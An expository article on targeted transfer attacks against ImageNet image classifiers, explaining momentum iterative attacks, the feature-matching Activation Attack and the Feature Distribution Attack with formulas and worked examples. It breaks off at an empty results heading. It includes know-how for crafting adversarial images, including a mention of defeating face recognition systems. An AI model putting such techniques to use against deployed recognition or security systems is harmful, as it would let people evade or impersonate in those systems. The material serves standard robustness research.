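# Adversarial attacks that match per-layer class feature distributions of a surrogate network

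## Targeted transfer attacks and the features inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on attacking image classifiers uses neural networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture's pixel values, computed to make the classifier return a wrong label while the picture still looks the same to a person. Adding the perturbation to the original picture produces an adversarial example.

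To compute a perturbation directly, an attacker needs to know how the network's output responds to each pixel, which normally requires having the network. But adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture. In a transfer attack, the attacker therefore alters the picture using a *surrogate model*, whose weights they have, and submits the result to the *victim model*, whose weights and architecture they do not know. (The original papers call these the "whitebox" and "blackbox" models.) In the standard version, the attacker does not test pictures on the victim beforehand, but has a surrogate trained on the same data and labels. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, pointed out that this last assumption may not hold, since the owners of a proprietary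 or security system may never publish its training data.

### The limit on the perturbation

Without a limit on the perturbation the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could paste in a photograph of something else. The usual limit applies to each pixel value separately. A digital picture stores every pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, and a limit of 16/255 means that no number may move by more than 16 of those 255 steps, about 6% of the range. A value of 100 in the clean picture must end between 84 and 116. If $x$ is the clean picture and $\delta$ the perturbation, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the condition is

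$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 16/255,$$

where the norm on the left is simply the largest change to any single value. It puts no limit on how many values change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, and an attack may move all of them by the full amount at once.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used this limit of 16/255 for their main experiments in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still treat it as common practice in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. The limit is fairly loose. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends 4/255 for attacks that seek any wrong answer, because larger perturbations may succeed by visibly damaging the picture. It keeps 16/255 for targeted attacks, which seek a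 particular wrong answer, because most of them almost never succeed at 4/255. Success rates for targeted attacks therefore reflect fairly heavy noise and are not evidence about subtler changes.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the victim returns any label other than the true one. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the victim returns one particular wrong label, the *target class*, which the attacker fixed beforehand. Two measures follow. Take $N$ attacked pictures, and write $F$ for the victim's choice of label, $y$ for the true label and $t$ for the target class. Then

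$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\#\{F(x+\delta) \neq y\}}{N}, \qquad \text{targeted success rate} = \frac{\#\{F(x+\delta) = t\}}{N}.$$

Researchers usually count only pictures that both networks label correctly when clean, so that they don't credit the attack with mistakes the victim makes anyway. Every targeted success is also an error, so the targeted success rate can never exceed the error rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a different measure, the "fooling rate", which is the share of examples that fooled the surrogate that also fool the victim. An attack that seldom works even on the surrogate can still have a high fooling rate.

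One result in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* shows how far error rate and targeted success rate can differ. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked 15,000 validation images, each with five randomly chosen target classes, using the targeted momentum iterative method (TMIM), then the standard baseline. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 and the victim a DenseNet-121. Over these 75,000 attacks, the error rate was 44.7% and the targeted success rate 3.0%, so the victim gave the target label in only about one in fifteen of the cases where the attack made it misclassify the image.

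Three per cent is still far above chance, since errors spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels would have given each target about 0.04%. Some effect specific to the target class therefore transfers between the networks, though it is small. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, reports nearly the same results for this attack and pair of networks, with an error rate of 44.3% and a targeted success rate of 2.9%.

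Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) had already documented this gap in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, the first large study of targeted transfer on ImageNet networks, which used 100 pictures and five models. Untargeted perturbations computed on VGG-16 left ResNet-50 correct on only 17% of the pictures. Targeted perturbations made ResNet-50 return the chosen label for 2% of them, and the rate across all pairs of different networks ranged from 0% to 4%. These perturbations were larger than a limit of 16/255 would permit, so the low targeted rates were not due to the perturbations being too small.

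Liu and colleagues also offered a geometric explanation for why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones. They started from one picture and recorded the label each network gave at every point in a plane around it. One axis of the plane was the direction in which VGG-16's loss rose fastest, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. The region in which a network still gave the true label had much the same outline in all five networks. A step that leaves this region for one network will therefore probably leave it for the others, which is all an untargeted attack needs. Farther from the picture, the labels differed between networks, even among three versions of ResNet, and no network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane. A targeted attack has to reach a region that is small or absent in most directions and whose location varies between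 networks. One picture is weak evidence for a general claim about geometry, but the explanation fits the success rates.

The remedy at the time was to attack several surrogates together. Liu and colleagues used four networks as joint surrogates and raised targeted success on a fifth to between 11% and 46%. Dong and colleagues cited this work and called single-surrogate targeted transfer on ImageNet impossible. Their own targeted tests used six surrogates and a limit of 48 steps, three times the usual limit, and reached 11% to 18% on victims without special defences. Attacks on inner layers instead assume that one surrogate is enough if the attacker makes better use of its internal features.

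### From pixels to probabilities

A convolutional network, the kind of classifier used in nearly all of this work, processes a picture through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a *channel*, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs and small values elsewhere. The stacked channels form the layer's *feature map*, written $f_l(x)$ for layer $l$ and picture $x$. The next layer takes this map as input, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Later layers generally have smaller grids but more of them, so their feature maps hold less detail about where something is and more about what it is.

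The two surrogates that matter most in the experiments of 2020 share this plan but connect their layers differently. Both begin with one large convolution and a pooling step, which reduce the picture to a grid of 56 by 56, and then pass through four stages. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which is built from blocks of three convolutions. The network adds each block's output to its input, so the block computes a correction to the map it receives. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the concatenated maps of all earlier layers in its block and appends 32 new channels. A transition layer between blocks halves the number of channels and the width of the grid.

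| Grid size | ResNet-50 | Channels at end of stage | DenseNet-121 | Channels at end of stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 3 blocks | 256 | 6 layers | 256 |
| 28 × 28 | 4 blocks | 512 | 12 layers | 512 |
| 14 × 14 | 6 blocks | 1,024 | 24 layers | 1,024 |
| 7 × 7 | 3 blocks | 2,048 | 16 layers | 1,024 |

Block counts for each stage identify a point in the network. In ResNet-50, 3,4,5 means the output of the fifth block of the third stage, after all three blocks of the first stage and all four of the second. Block counts are less ambiguous than the layer numbers in the two 2020 papers, because the same point is layer 8 in the earlier paper and layer 10 in the later one.

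After the last stage the network averages each channel over its grid, and a final layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, one per class, known as *logits*. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. To steer that answer towards a target class $t$, an attack needs a single number that says how far away it still is, and the usual choice is the *cross-entropy* loss,

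$$J(x, t) = -\log p_t.$$

If the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and it approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1.

### The momentum iterative update

The attacker has the surrogate's weights, so they can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the picture, which gives how much the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. Dong and colleagues built their method around this gradient and used it to win both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2017. The targeted form, TMIM, starts from the clean picture, $x_0 = x$, with a running total of zero, $g_0 = 0$, and repeats five steps.

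1. Pass the current picture $x_k$ through the surrogate and compute the gradient $\nabla_x J(x_k, t)$.
2. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries.
3. Add the result to the running total, after multiplying the old total by a decay factor $\mu$:
$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k, t)\|_1}.$$
4. Keep only the sign of each entry in the total, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss:
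$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1}).$$
5. Clip the picture, so that every value stays within $\epsilon$ of its original and between 0 and 1.

An untargeted attack runs the same loop with the true label in place of $t$ and a plus sign in the fourth step, to increase the loss on the true label.

The division in the second step keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total, since gradients differ widely in scale from one iteration to the next. With $\mu = 1$, the value that worked best on unseen networks, every past gradient has the same weight in the total. Because the update uses only the sign, a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, which suits a limit that is the same for all values. Whether the clipping has any effect depends on the step size. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\epsilon$ divided by the number of iterations,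 so their perturbation could not exceed the limit. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, the attacks took ten steps of 2/255, which could change a value by 20/255, and the clipping limited the change to 16/255.

Momentum is especially useful for transfer. Without it, more iterations make the attack stronger on the surrogate but gradually weaker on other networks. In Dong and colleagues' untargeted tests from one network of the Inception family to another, ten iterations fooled the victim 22.8% of the time without momentum and 48.8% with it. They attribute the difference to a kind of overfitting, in which the plain method gets stuck in small regions of wrong answers specific to the surrogate, while averaging over past gradients moves the image past them. They found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which fits this explanation but also fits another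 they noted, that steadier steps add up to a larger perturbation within the same limit.

The 3.0% above comes from an attack run for ten iterations, a normal length in 2020. Wang and colleagues now run targeted attacks for 300 iterations, so the 3.0% is a weak baseline for comparisons.

### A hypothesis about shared features

TMIM uses only the surrogate's last layer to guide its changes to the image. Any change that raises the target class's probability there counts as progress, even if it works only because of how that particular network divides up its outputs. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich and colleagues proposed using an inner layer instead. Their attack alters the image until its feature map at that layer resembles those of the target class, as measured by a small auxiliary classifier. It keeps TMIM's momentum loop but replaces the loss.

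The reasoning is that training leads different networks to learn similar features but leaves more freedom in how they use them. Any network that distinguishes owls from fire trucks needs some response to feathers and to wheels, whatever its architecture. How it weighs these responses to separate 1,000 classes may differ from other networks. Inkawhich and colleagues call the earlier, shared features task-specific or data-specific and the later ones model-specific, and they suppose that a network shifts from one kind to the other at some depth.

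Later work gives this idea mixed support. Wang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that different architectures share more meaning in their intermediate features than in their final logits, yet only one of the three attacks they class as feature-based had a higher average success rate than the attacks on logits. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that perturbations of the input picture transferred between classifiers, as usual, but perturbations added directly to a layer's internal representation showed little or no transfer. A feature-based attack does not edit the victim's representation directly; it alters the picture, and the victim computes its own features from that. The result therefore counts against the idea that two networks encode the same features in the same coordinates, but does not settle whether one picture can produce features of the target class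 in both.

The hypothesis can be tested experimentally. If networks share inner features more widely than decision boundaries, targeted attacks should succeed more often on the victim as the attacker moves to deeper layers of the surrogate, where the classes have become distinct. Success should then fall towards the output, where the representation is more specific to the surrogate. The layer that works best should also stay about the same when the victim changes, because it depends on the surrogate.

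## Copying the features of one target image: the Activation Attack of 2019

The simplest way to make an image's internal features resemble those of a class is to copy them from one image of that class. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a transfer attack based on this idea, called the Activation Attack. The attacker picks a layer of the surrogate and an image of the target class, then alters the source image to bring its feature map at that layer as close as possible to the target image's. The attack needs no auxiliary classifier. It worked very well on a ten-class dataset but hardly at all on ImageNet.

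### Earlier work on feature matching

Two groups had already matched features this way, though neither was aiming for transfer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source picture and a "guide" picture of another class. They searched within 10/255 of the source for the picture whose features were nearest to the guide's. They tried 100 random pairs from ImageNet, matching a late layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. CaffeNet gave the guide's label to 95% of the altered pictures, although the objective contained no labels. When they tested pictures made on one network on other networks, those networks misclassified 54% on average, but usually did not give the guide's label. Liu and colleagues found the same gap between error rate and targeted success with attacks on the output.

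Sabour and colleagues also ran the attack on a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights. At the late layer, about 12% of the original distance to the guide image's features remained in both this network and the trained one. An attacker can therefore match features that have no learned meaning, so a close match on the surrogate is weak evidence that another network will return the target class.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, applied feature matching to face recognition. Many such systems store a descriptor for each known person, taken from a late layer of a network, instead of using a list of classes. They accept a new photograph if its descriptor is close enough to the stored one. Rozsa and colleagues altered photographs of twelve people to match the stored descriptors of about 2,600 others, and succeeded for every one of them. They attacked only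 the network they had used to compute the perturbation, and assumed the results would carry over to other architectures.

Distance to a single point is the right objective here because the system itself decides by that distance. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of image classifiers and face recognition systems, describes still using the method to move one photograph's descriptor towards that of a chosen gallery image. The Activation Attack applied the same objective to a classifier with 1,000 labels, which does not decide by distance to a single point.

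### The objective and the target picture

Write $x_t$ for the target picture. The loss is the Euclidean distance between its feature map at layer $l$ and that of the perturbed source picture, each flattened into one long list of numbers:

$$J_{AA}(x+\delta,\, x_t) = \| f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x_t) \|_2 .$$

The attack replaces the cross-entropy in TMIM's momentum loop with this loss and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged. Rozsa and colleagues had used half the squared distance, but this makes no difference to the update because the two gradients point the same way and dividing by the L1 norm removes the difference in length. The Activation Attack added momentum and a fixed limit on the perturbation to their method, and Inkawhich and colleagues designed it to transfer to a second network.

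To choose $x_t$, Inkawhich and colleagues kept a library of images for each class, with 100 per class for the ten-class dataset and 20 per class for ImageNet. For each source image, they drew a target class at random and took the library image from that class whose features at layer $l$ were *furthest* from the source's.

The attack works on a victim only if three assumptions hold. Moving the feature map must change the surrogate's classification, which the loss does not directly measure. The victim must have learned similar features, so that a change to the image that alters the surrogate's features also alters the victim's. And the classes must lie in similar directions from one another in both networks, or a step towards "plane" in the surrogate will lead somewhere else in the victim.

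### Results with ten classes

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a ResNet-50 and a VGG19, an older design that simply stacks convolutions. Their test error rates were between 4.7% and 6.6%. The attacks on the 10,000 test pictures ran for ten steps with a limit of 0.07 (about 18/255). The baselines were TMIM and two versions of the same iterative attack without momentum. For ImageNet, they used pretrained networks with error rates of about 25% and attacked 15,000 pictures. The victim in every row below is a ResNet-50, and the Activation Attack uses its best layer.

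| Surrogate and data | TMIM: error rate | TMIM: targeted success | Activation Attack: error rate | Activation Attack: targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 37.7% | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 47.8% | 2.3% | 80.6% | 2.6% |

The gain of over 30% cited in the paper's abstract is the attack's best case, the 32.6-percentage-point rise in targeted success in the first row. With VGG19 as surrogate, the gain was 17.9 points. Inkawhich and colleagues also used DenseNet-121 against five different victims on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The Activation Attack reached 79% to 83%, compared with 68% to 73% for TMIM. The attack did better in every test on these two datasets.

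Both datasets have only ten classes, which makes a targeted hit much easier. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each target would get about 10%. The 75% rate is still far above that, and about four in five of the victim's errors fell on the chosen class. All three assumptions seem to hold fairly closely for networks that solve an easy task well.

### How success varied with the layer

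Inkawhich and colleagues then fixed the limit at 0.07 and ran the attack from one layer at a time, using layers throughout each surrogate. The attack's strength depended heavily on the layer, and some layers produced weak attacks. In the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121, deep layers worked best, with the peak at the end of the last block. In VGG19, the peak came at the ninth of sixteen convolutions.

The curve of attack success against layer depth kept its shape when the victim changed. This helps an attacker who cannot test layers on the real victim. They can take two networks of their own, find the surrogate layer that transfers best from one to the other, and use that layer against a network they have never seen. The evidence in 2019 was thin, since the sweeps over layers covered only two victims for each of two surrogates, all trained on CIFAR-10. The SVHN tests had more victims but no sweep. Gao,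 Cheng and colleagues (2021) later provided better evidence on ImageNet in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*. They used each of four architectures as the surrogate against the other three, and again found similar trends across victims.

The architecture alone does not determine the best layer, however. With a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, the early and middle layers did better in the 2019 experiments, and the best was the end of the second block (6,12), well before the CIFAR-10 peak. Gao and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, with success rising towards the deeper layers of DenseNet-121. The disagreement remains unexplained. Gao and colleagues used easier targets in that sweep, assigning each picture the label with the second-highest confidence, but they reported that the choice of target label did not change the trend over layers.

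Inkawhich and colleagues looked for a property of the surrogate that would predict the best layer without testing every layer. For each layer, they measured the average angle between the feature maps of two pictures from the same class and of two pictures from different classes. Layers whose attacks transferred well had a clear gap between the two averages. Classes separated late in DenseNet-121 and earlier in VGG19, which matched where transfer peaked, but the layer with the widest gap was not always the best one. Attacks on good layers also tended to move pictures further along the two directions in which clean pictures vary most, while keeping them closer to the original overall. On SVHN, they used these two signs to choose layers in advance, and attacks on those layers beat the baselines. They did not test every layer there, so it is unclear whether others would have done better, and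 they called their analysis inconclusive.

### Why it failed on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the attack raised the error rate by 33 points over TMIM but targeted success by only 0.3 points, or about 48 more hits in 15,000 attempts. That hardly counts as a gain, especially since the layer was chosen as the best of many. The additional errors were almost all labels that the attacker had not chosen. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) concludes that information from inner layers transfers but is not sensitive to the target label. This fits the ImageNet results but not those on CIFAR-10, where using inner features made the victim model predict the target label three times in four.

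When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with random target classes, the Activation Attack did worse than the momentum baseline on all twelve pairs of networks. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it reached 1.8%, compared with 2.4% for the baseline. Their best layer for DenseNet-121 was near the end of the last block, much deeper than the one Inkawhich and colleagues chose, which may explain part of the difference.

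The supplement to the 2019 paper reports that, on the surrogate itself, TMIM produced the target label for 99.99% of the ImageNet pictures and the Activation Attack for only 20.1%. Most of the Activation Attack's attempts therefore failed before any transfer to another network. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that in a much larger feature space, with many more classes and boundaries, getting fairly close to one example within the limit is no longer enough to land in its class. This is plausible given the sizes involved. At the layer they used, a feature map holds 28 × 28 × 512 numbers, about 400,000, and the attack tries to match all of them by slightly adjusting 150,528 pixel values.

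Of the Activation Attack's pictures that reached the target class on the surrogate, 8.6% also reached it on the victim, compared with 2.3% for TMIM. This is weak evidence that feature-based perturbations transfer better once they succeed, because the Activation Attack's successes are a selected fifth of the pictures and probably include many easy pairs of classes. The difficulty of the pair makes a large difference. When Gao and colleagues replaced random targets with the second most likely label, the same attack's success rate on the same two networks rose from 1.8% to 18.9%.

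### One point and a region

To see what goes wrong, consider a toy feature map of just two numbers. The first measures how much the animal in the picture looks like a dog, and the second measures where in the picture it is. The network classifies the picture as a dog whenever the first number is at least 5, regardless of the second, so the dog class is a half-plane. The source picture, a cat, has features $(0, 0)$, and the limit on the perturbation lets the attacker move them by up to 6 units in any direction.

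The library holds two dogs, one at $(8, 1)$ and one at $(8, 8)$. Their distances from the source are 8.1 and 11.3, so the rule of 2019 selects the second. Six units in a straight line towards it end at

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{8^2+8^2}}\,(8, 8) \approx (4.2,\ 4.2),$$

which is still short of the region. The loss has fallen by more than half, and half of the squared distance travelled went into moving the animal across the picture. Had the attacker aimed at the first dog, the same 6 units would have ended at about $(6.0,\ 0.7)$, inside the region. And an attacker who knew the region could have ignored both dogs and moved straight along the first axis, crossing the boundary after 5 units.

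Real feature maps keep the layout of the picture, and Euclidean distance compares two maps place by place. Gao and colleagues point out that a dog on the left and the same dog on the right therefore count as far apart, so picking the furthest picture tends to select one where the animal is in a different place rather than the one that differs most in meaning. Their attack also copies one picture but compares statistics that ignore position, and it beat the Activation Attack on all twelve pairs.

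Even with position removed, a single image is a limited description of its class. A photo of a dog has its own background, lighting and pose, and the loss rewards copying these as much as copying the features that make the animal a dog. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues later gave this as the reason the method was hard to scale, and added that its success is sensitive to the choice of target image.

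The 2019 paper proposed aiming at the average of many pictures of the class, much as Rozsa and colleagues had done with stored descriptors averaged over up to 50 photographs of a person. In the toy example, an average dog might sit at $(8, 4)$, and moving 6 units towards it would end at $(5.4,\ 2.7)$, just inside the region. Averaging cancels some of the peculiarities of single pictures, but part of the attack's movement still goes towards the average position, which an image doesn't need to match to belong to the class. To avoid this unnecessary movement, the attacker needs an estimate of the region itself, which the auxiliary classifiers of the Feature Distribution Attack were designed to supply.

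## Training a classifier per layer and class: the Feature Distribution Attack of 2020

The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) estimates the target region with auxiliary classifiers, which Inkawhich and colleagues introduced in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. Each classifier learns to recognise one class from one layer's feature maps, and the attack changes the picture to raise the target classifier's probability. In the toy example with the two dogs, the gradient of such a classifier would point along the first axis.

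### One classifier for each layer and class

The attacker needs a trained surrogate and the data for its task, here the ImageNet training set. They pick a layer $l$ and cut the surrogate off after it, so that it turns an image $x$ into the feature map $f_l(x)$. Keeping the surrogate's weights fixed, they then train a new network $g_{l,c}$ on these feature maps as a one-versus-all classifier for a class $c$. For example, a fire-truck classifier is trained to separate fire trucks from the other 999 classes.

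Every auxiliary classifier has the same design, whatever the layer or class. The feature map, flattened into one long list, feeds two hidden layers of 200 units each and then a single output unit. That unit produces a score $s$, which can be any number, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 6.9 gives 0.999, and a score of −6.9 gives 0.001.

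The networks that Inkawhich and colleagues call small are shallow, but they can have many weights. The feature map after block 3,4,5 of ResNet-50 holds 14 × 14 × 1,024 numbers, or 200,704, and connecting each of them to 200 units takes 40 million weights, compared with about 25 million in all of ResNet-50. The same group switched to a convolutional design with far fewer weights in its next paper.

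The attack needs one classifier for each class at each layer, so covering 14 layers of ResNet-50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 14,000 classifiers. Most of the experiments therefore used ten randomly chosen classes, including grey owl, goose, hippo, cannon and fire truck. Inkawhich and colleagues used these ten-class tests to find the best transfer layer of each surrogate, then trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at one layer of DenseNet-121 (6,12,24) and one layer of ResNet-50 (3,4,5).

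For training, they passed batches from the whole ImageNet training set through the truncated surrogate. Each class has only about 1,300 of the 1.28 million training pictures, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 99.9% of the time. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues addressed this by filling each batch with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The earlier Feature Distribution Attack paper says only that its batches were "unbiased", which could mean an equal mix or the natural frequencies. The choice affects how to interpret the classifier's probabilities.

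### Three objectives

With $t$ again the target class and $y$ the true class, the plain attack looks for the perturbation that makes the target classifier as confident as possible,

$$\max_\delta \; p(t \mid f_l(x+\delta)),$$

within the usual limit of 16/255. Inkawhich and colleagues also tried two extensions, both meant to drive the picture further from where it started. The minimise-source version ("+ms" in the paper) adds the auxiliary classifier for the true class and tries to lower its probability at the same time:

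$$\max_\delta \; \lambda\, p(t \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - (1-\lambda)\, p(y \mid f_l(x+\delta)), \qquad \lambda = 0.8.$$

This requires a trained classifier for the class of every picture under attack as well as for every target. The feature-distance version ("+fd") needs only the target's classifier. Its extra term rewards the relative distance $D$, which is how far the feature map has moved from that of the clean picture, as a fraction of the clean map's length. With $z$ for the clean map and $z'$ for the perturbed one, the distance and the objective are

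$$D = \frac{\|z'-z\|_2}{\|z\|_2}, \qquad \max_\delta \; p(t \mid z') + \eta D, \qquad \eta = 10^{-6}.$$

Inkawhich and colleagues found both weights by experiment. The second looks like a misprint because it makes the extra term so small. If the perturbation moved the feature map by a distance equal to the map's own length, the term would equal one millionth, while the probability it is added to can rise by nearly 1.

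### Ten steps from a goose to a fire truck

For example, an attacker might start with a picture of a goose and choose fire truck as the target class, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 3,4,5 as the layer. The attacker joins the truncated surrogate, which has 12 of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, to the fire-truck classifier. The combined network takes the picture as input and outputs a probability $p$ for the fire-truck class. The loss is the binary cross-entropy for the answer "yes", $-\log p$, so if the clean goose picture gets a probability of 0.0025, its loss is about 6.0.

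The attack then follows TMIM's momentum loop, with a decay factor of 1 and a step size of 1.6/255. Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm gives its 150,528 entries an average absolute value of about 6.6 millionths.

In an example with invented gradients, one pixel value starts at 100. On the first step, its gradient entry is −8 millionths, meaning that a higher value would lower the loss, and the value rises to 101.6. On the second step, the entry is +3 millionths, but the running total is still negative, at −5 millionths, so the value rises again, to 103.2. On the third step, the entry is +7 millionths, which brings the total to +2 millionths, and the value drops back to 101.6. If the value rises seven times and falls three times, it ends at 106.4.

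Ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to 16/255, so the attack cannot exceed the limit and only has to keep each pixel value between 0 and 255. Since the number of steps is even, the final change to a value is a multiple of 3.2/255, unless the value is clipped or its gradient is zero at some step.

The attack does not use the surrogate's own predicted label. It stops after ten steps whether or not ResNet-50 would classify the result as a fire truck, and often it would not. Inkawhich and colleagues later noted that feature maps in the middle of a network could reach nearly 100% probability for the target class without the network predicting that class.

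### What the classifier estimates

An auxiliary classifier for fire trucks estimates $p(c \mid z)$, the probability that a picture shows a fire truck given its features $z = f_l(x)$. The paper describes these classifiers as models of the class-wise feature distributions, hence the attack's name. But the distribution of features given the class is a different function, $q_c(z)$, that measures how common each feature map is among pictures of fire trucks.

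Bayes' rule connects the two. Let $\pi$ be the share of fire trucks in the training batches and $q_{\text{rest}}(z)$ the density of feature maps among all other pictures. Then

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\pi\, q_c(z)}{\pi\, q_c(z) + (1-\pi)\, q_{\text{rest}}(z)}.$$

The probability of the opposite answer has the same denominator, with $(1-\pi)\,q_{\text{rest}}(z)$ on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

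$$\frac{p(c \mid z)}{1-p(c \mid z)} = \frac{q_c(z)}{q_{\text{rest}}(z)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The odds are a density ratio times the prior odds. Statisticians use this identity to estimate ratios of densities that they could not estimate separately. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, set the two priors equal, which makes the prior odds 1, and prove that minimising binary cross-entropy amounts to learning the ratio. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on statistical tests for AI agent runs, keeps the prior odds and estimates them from calibration data.

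For the attack the prior odds hardly matter. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$s = \log\frac{q_c(z)}{q_{\text{rest}}(z)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

and the second term is a constant, which contributes nothing to the gradient of the score. It does matter for reading the probabilities. With balanced batches, $p = 0.999$ means that the feature map is 999 times as common among fire trucks as among other pictures. With natural frequencies, where the prior odds are 1 to 999, the same probability means a ratio of about a million.

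Either way, the plain attack increases a density ratio, which can be very large even where both densities are tiny. Suppose a layer outputs a single number $z$, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for the target class and 0 for everything else. The log of the density ratio is then $2z - 2$, which grows without bound as $z$ increases.

| Feature value $z$ | Density ratio | Classifier's probability, equal priors | Density within the target class, relative to its peak |
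|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 6 | 22,000 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 66 million | 0.999999985 | 0.00000000000001 |

The most typical member of the class, at $z = 2$, gets a score of only 0.88. At $z = 10$ the score is nearly 1, although almost no picture of the class has features like that. An attacker who follows the gradient will push the features past those of typical members, as far as the limit allows. A high score therefore means that the features are less unusual for a fire truck than for anything else, but they may still be unlike those of natural fire trucks.

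Unlike this perfect classifier, a real one has to learn from samples, and away from them its output depends on how it extrapolates. *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that where both densities are zero, the ratio takes the indeterminate form 0/0, so no correct answer exists. Neural networks still tend to give a confident answer there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, almost always give high confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), which proposes an extra class as a remedy, gives a geometric explanation.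 As an input is scaled up, a ReLU network eventually behaves like a single linear function plus a constant, so its score generally keeps rising or falling. This result concerns points at arbitrary distances, but the attack can change the pixels by only 16/255, so how well the result applies to FDA depends on how far that change can push the feature map.

Even close to the data, the size of the ratio may be badly wrong. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) describe a "density chasm", in which two distributions lie so far apart that a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio poorly. They saw this whenever the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, exceeded about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). In high dimensions it can easily reach hundreds. More data helps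 very little. In their one-dimensional example, the estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and the sample size had to grow exponentially to reduce the error linearly. In an extreme case from *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024), a classifier trained to tell images from noise reaches very high accuracy without learning anything meaningful about images. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) still report this limit in a recent survey, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, and add that no ratio exists if one distribution reaches places that the other never does.

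An auxiliary classifier with about 1,300 positive examples in a space of 200,704 dimensions probably has the same problem, although nobody has measured the divergence between these feature distributions. The 0.999 figure therefore may not measure how much an attacked goose resembles a fire truck. The same caution applies to disruption, since Inkawhich and colleagues compute it from the same classifiers.

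For an attack, though, the ratio may well be a better objective than the density. The victim network also has to choose between classes, so evidence that favours fire truck over everything else changes its decision, even if that evidence isn't typical of fire trucks. The attack needs only a useful direction from the classifier, which the classifier can supply even if it gets the size of the ratio wrong. Modelling the density itself from 1,300 examples would be much harder. Whether the direction is useful on another network has to be tested by experiment.

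### Results over 1,000 classes

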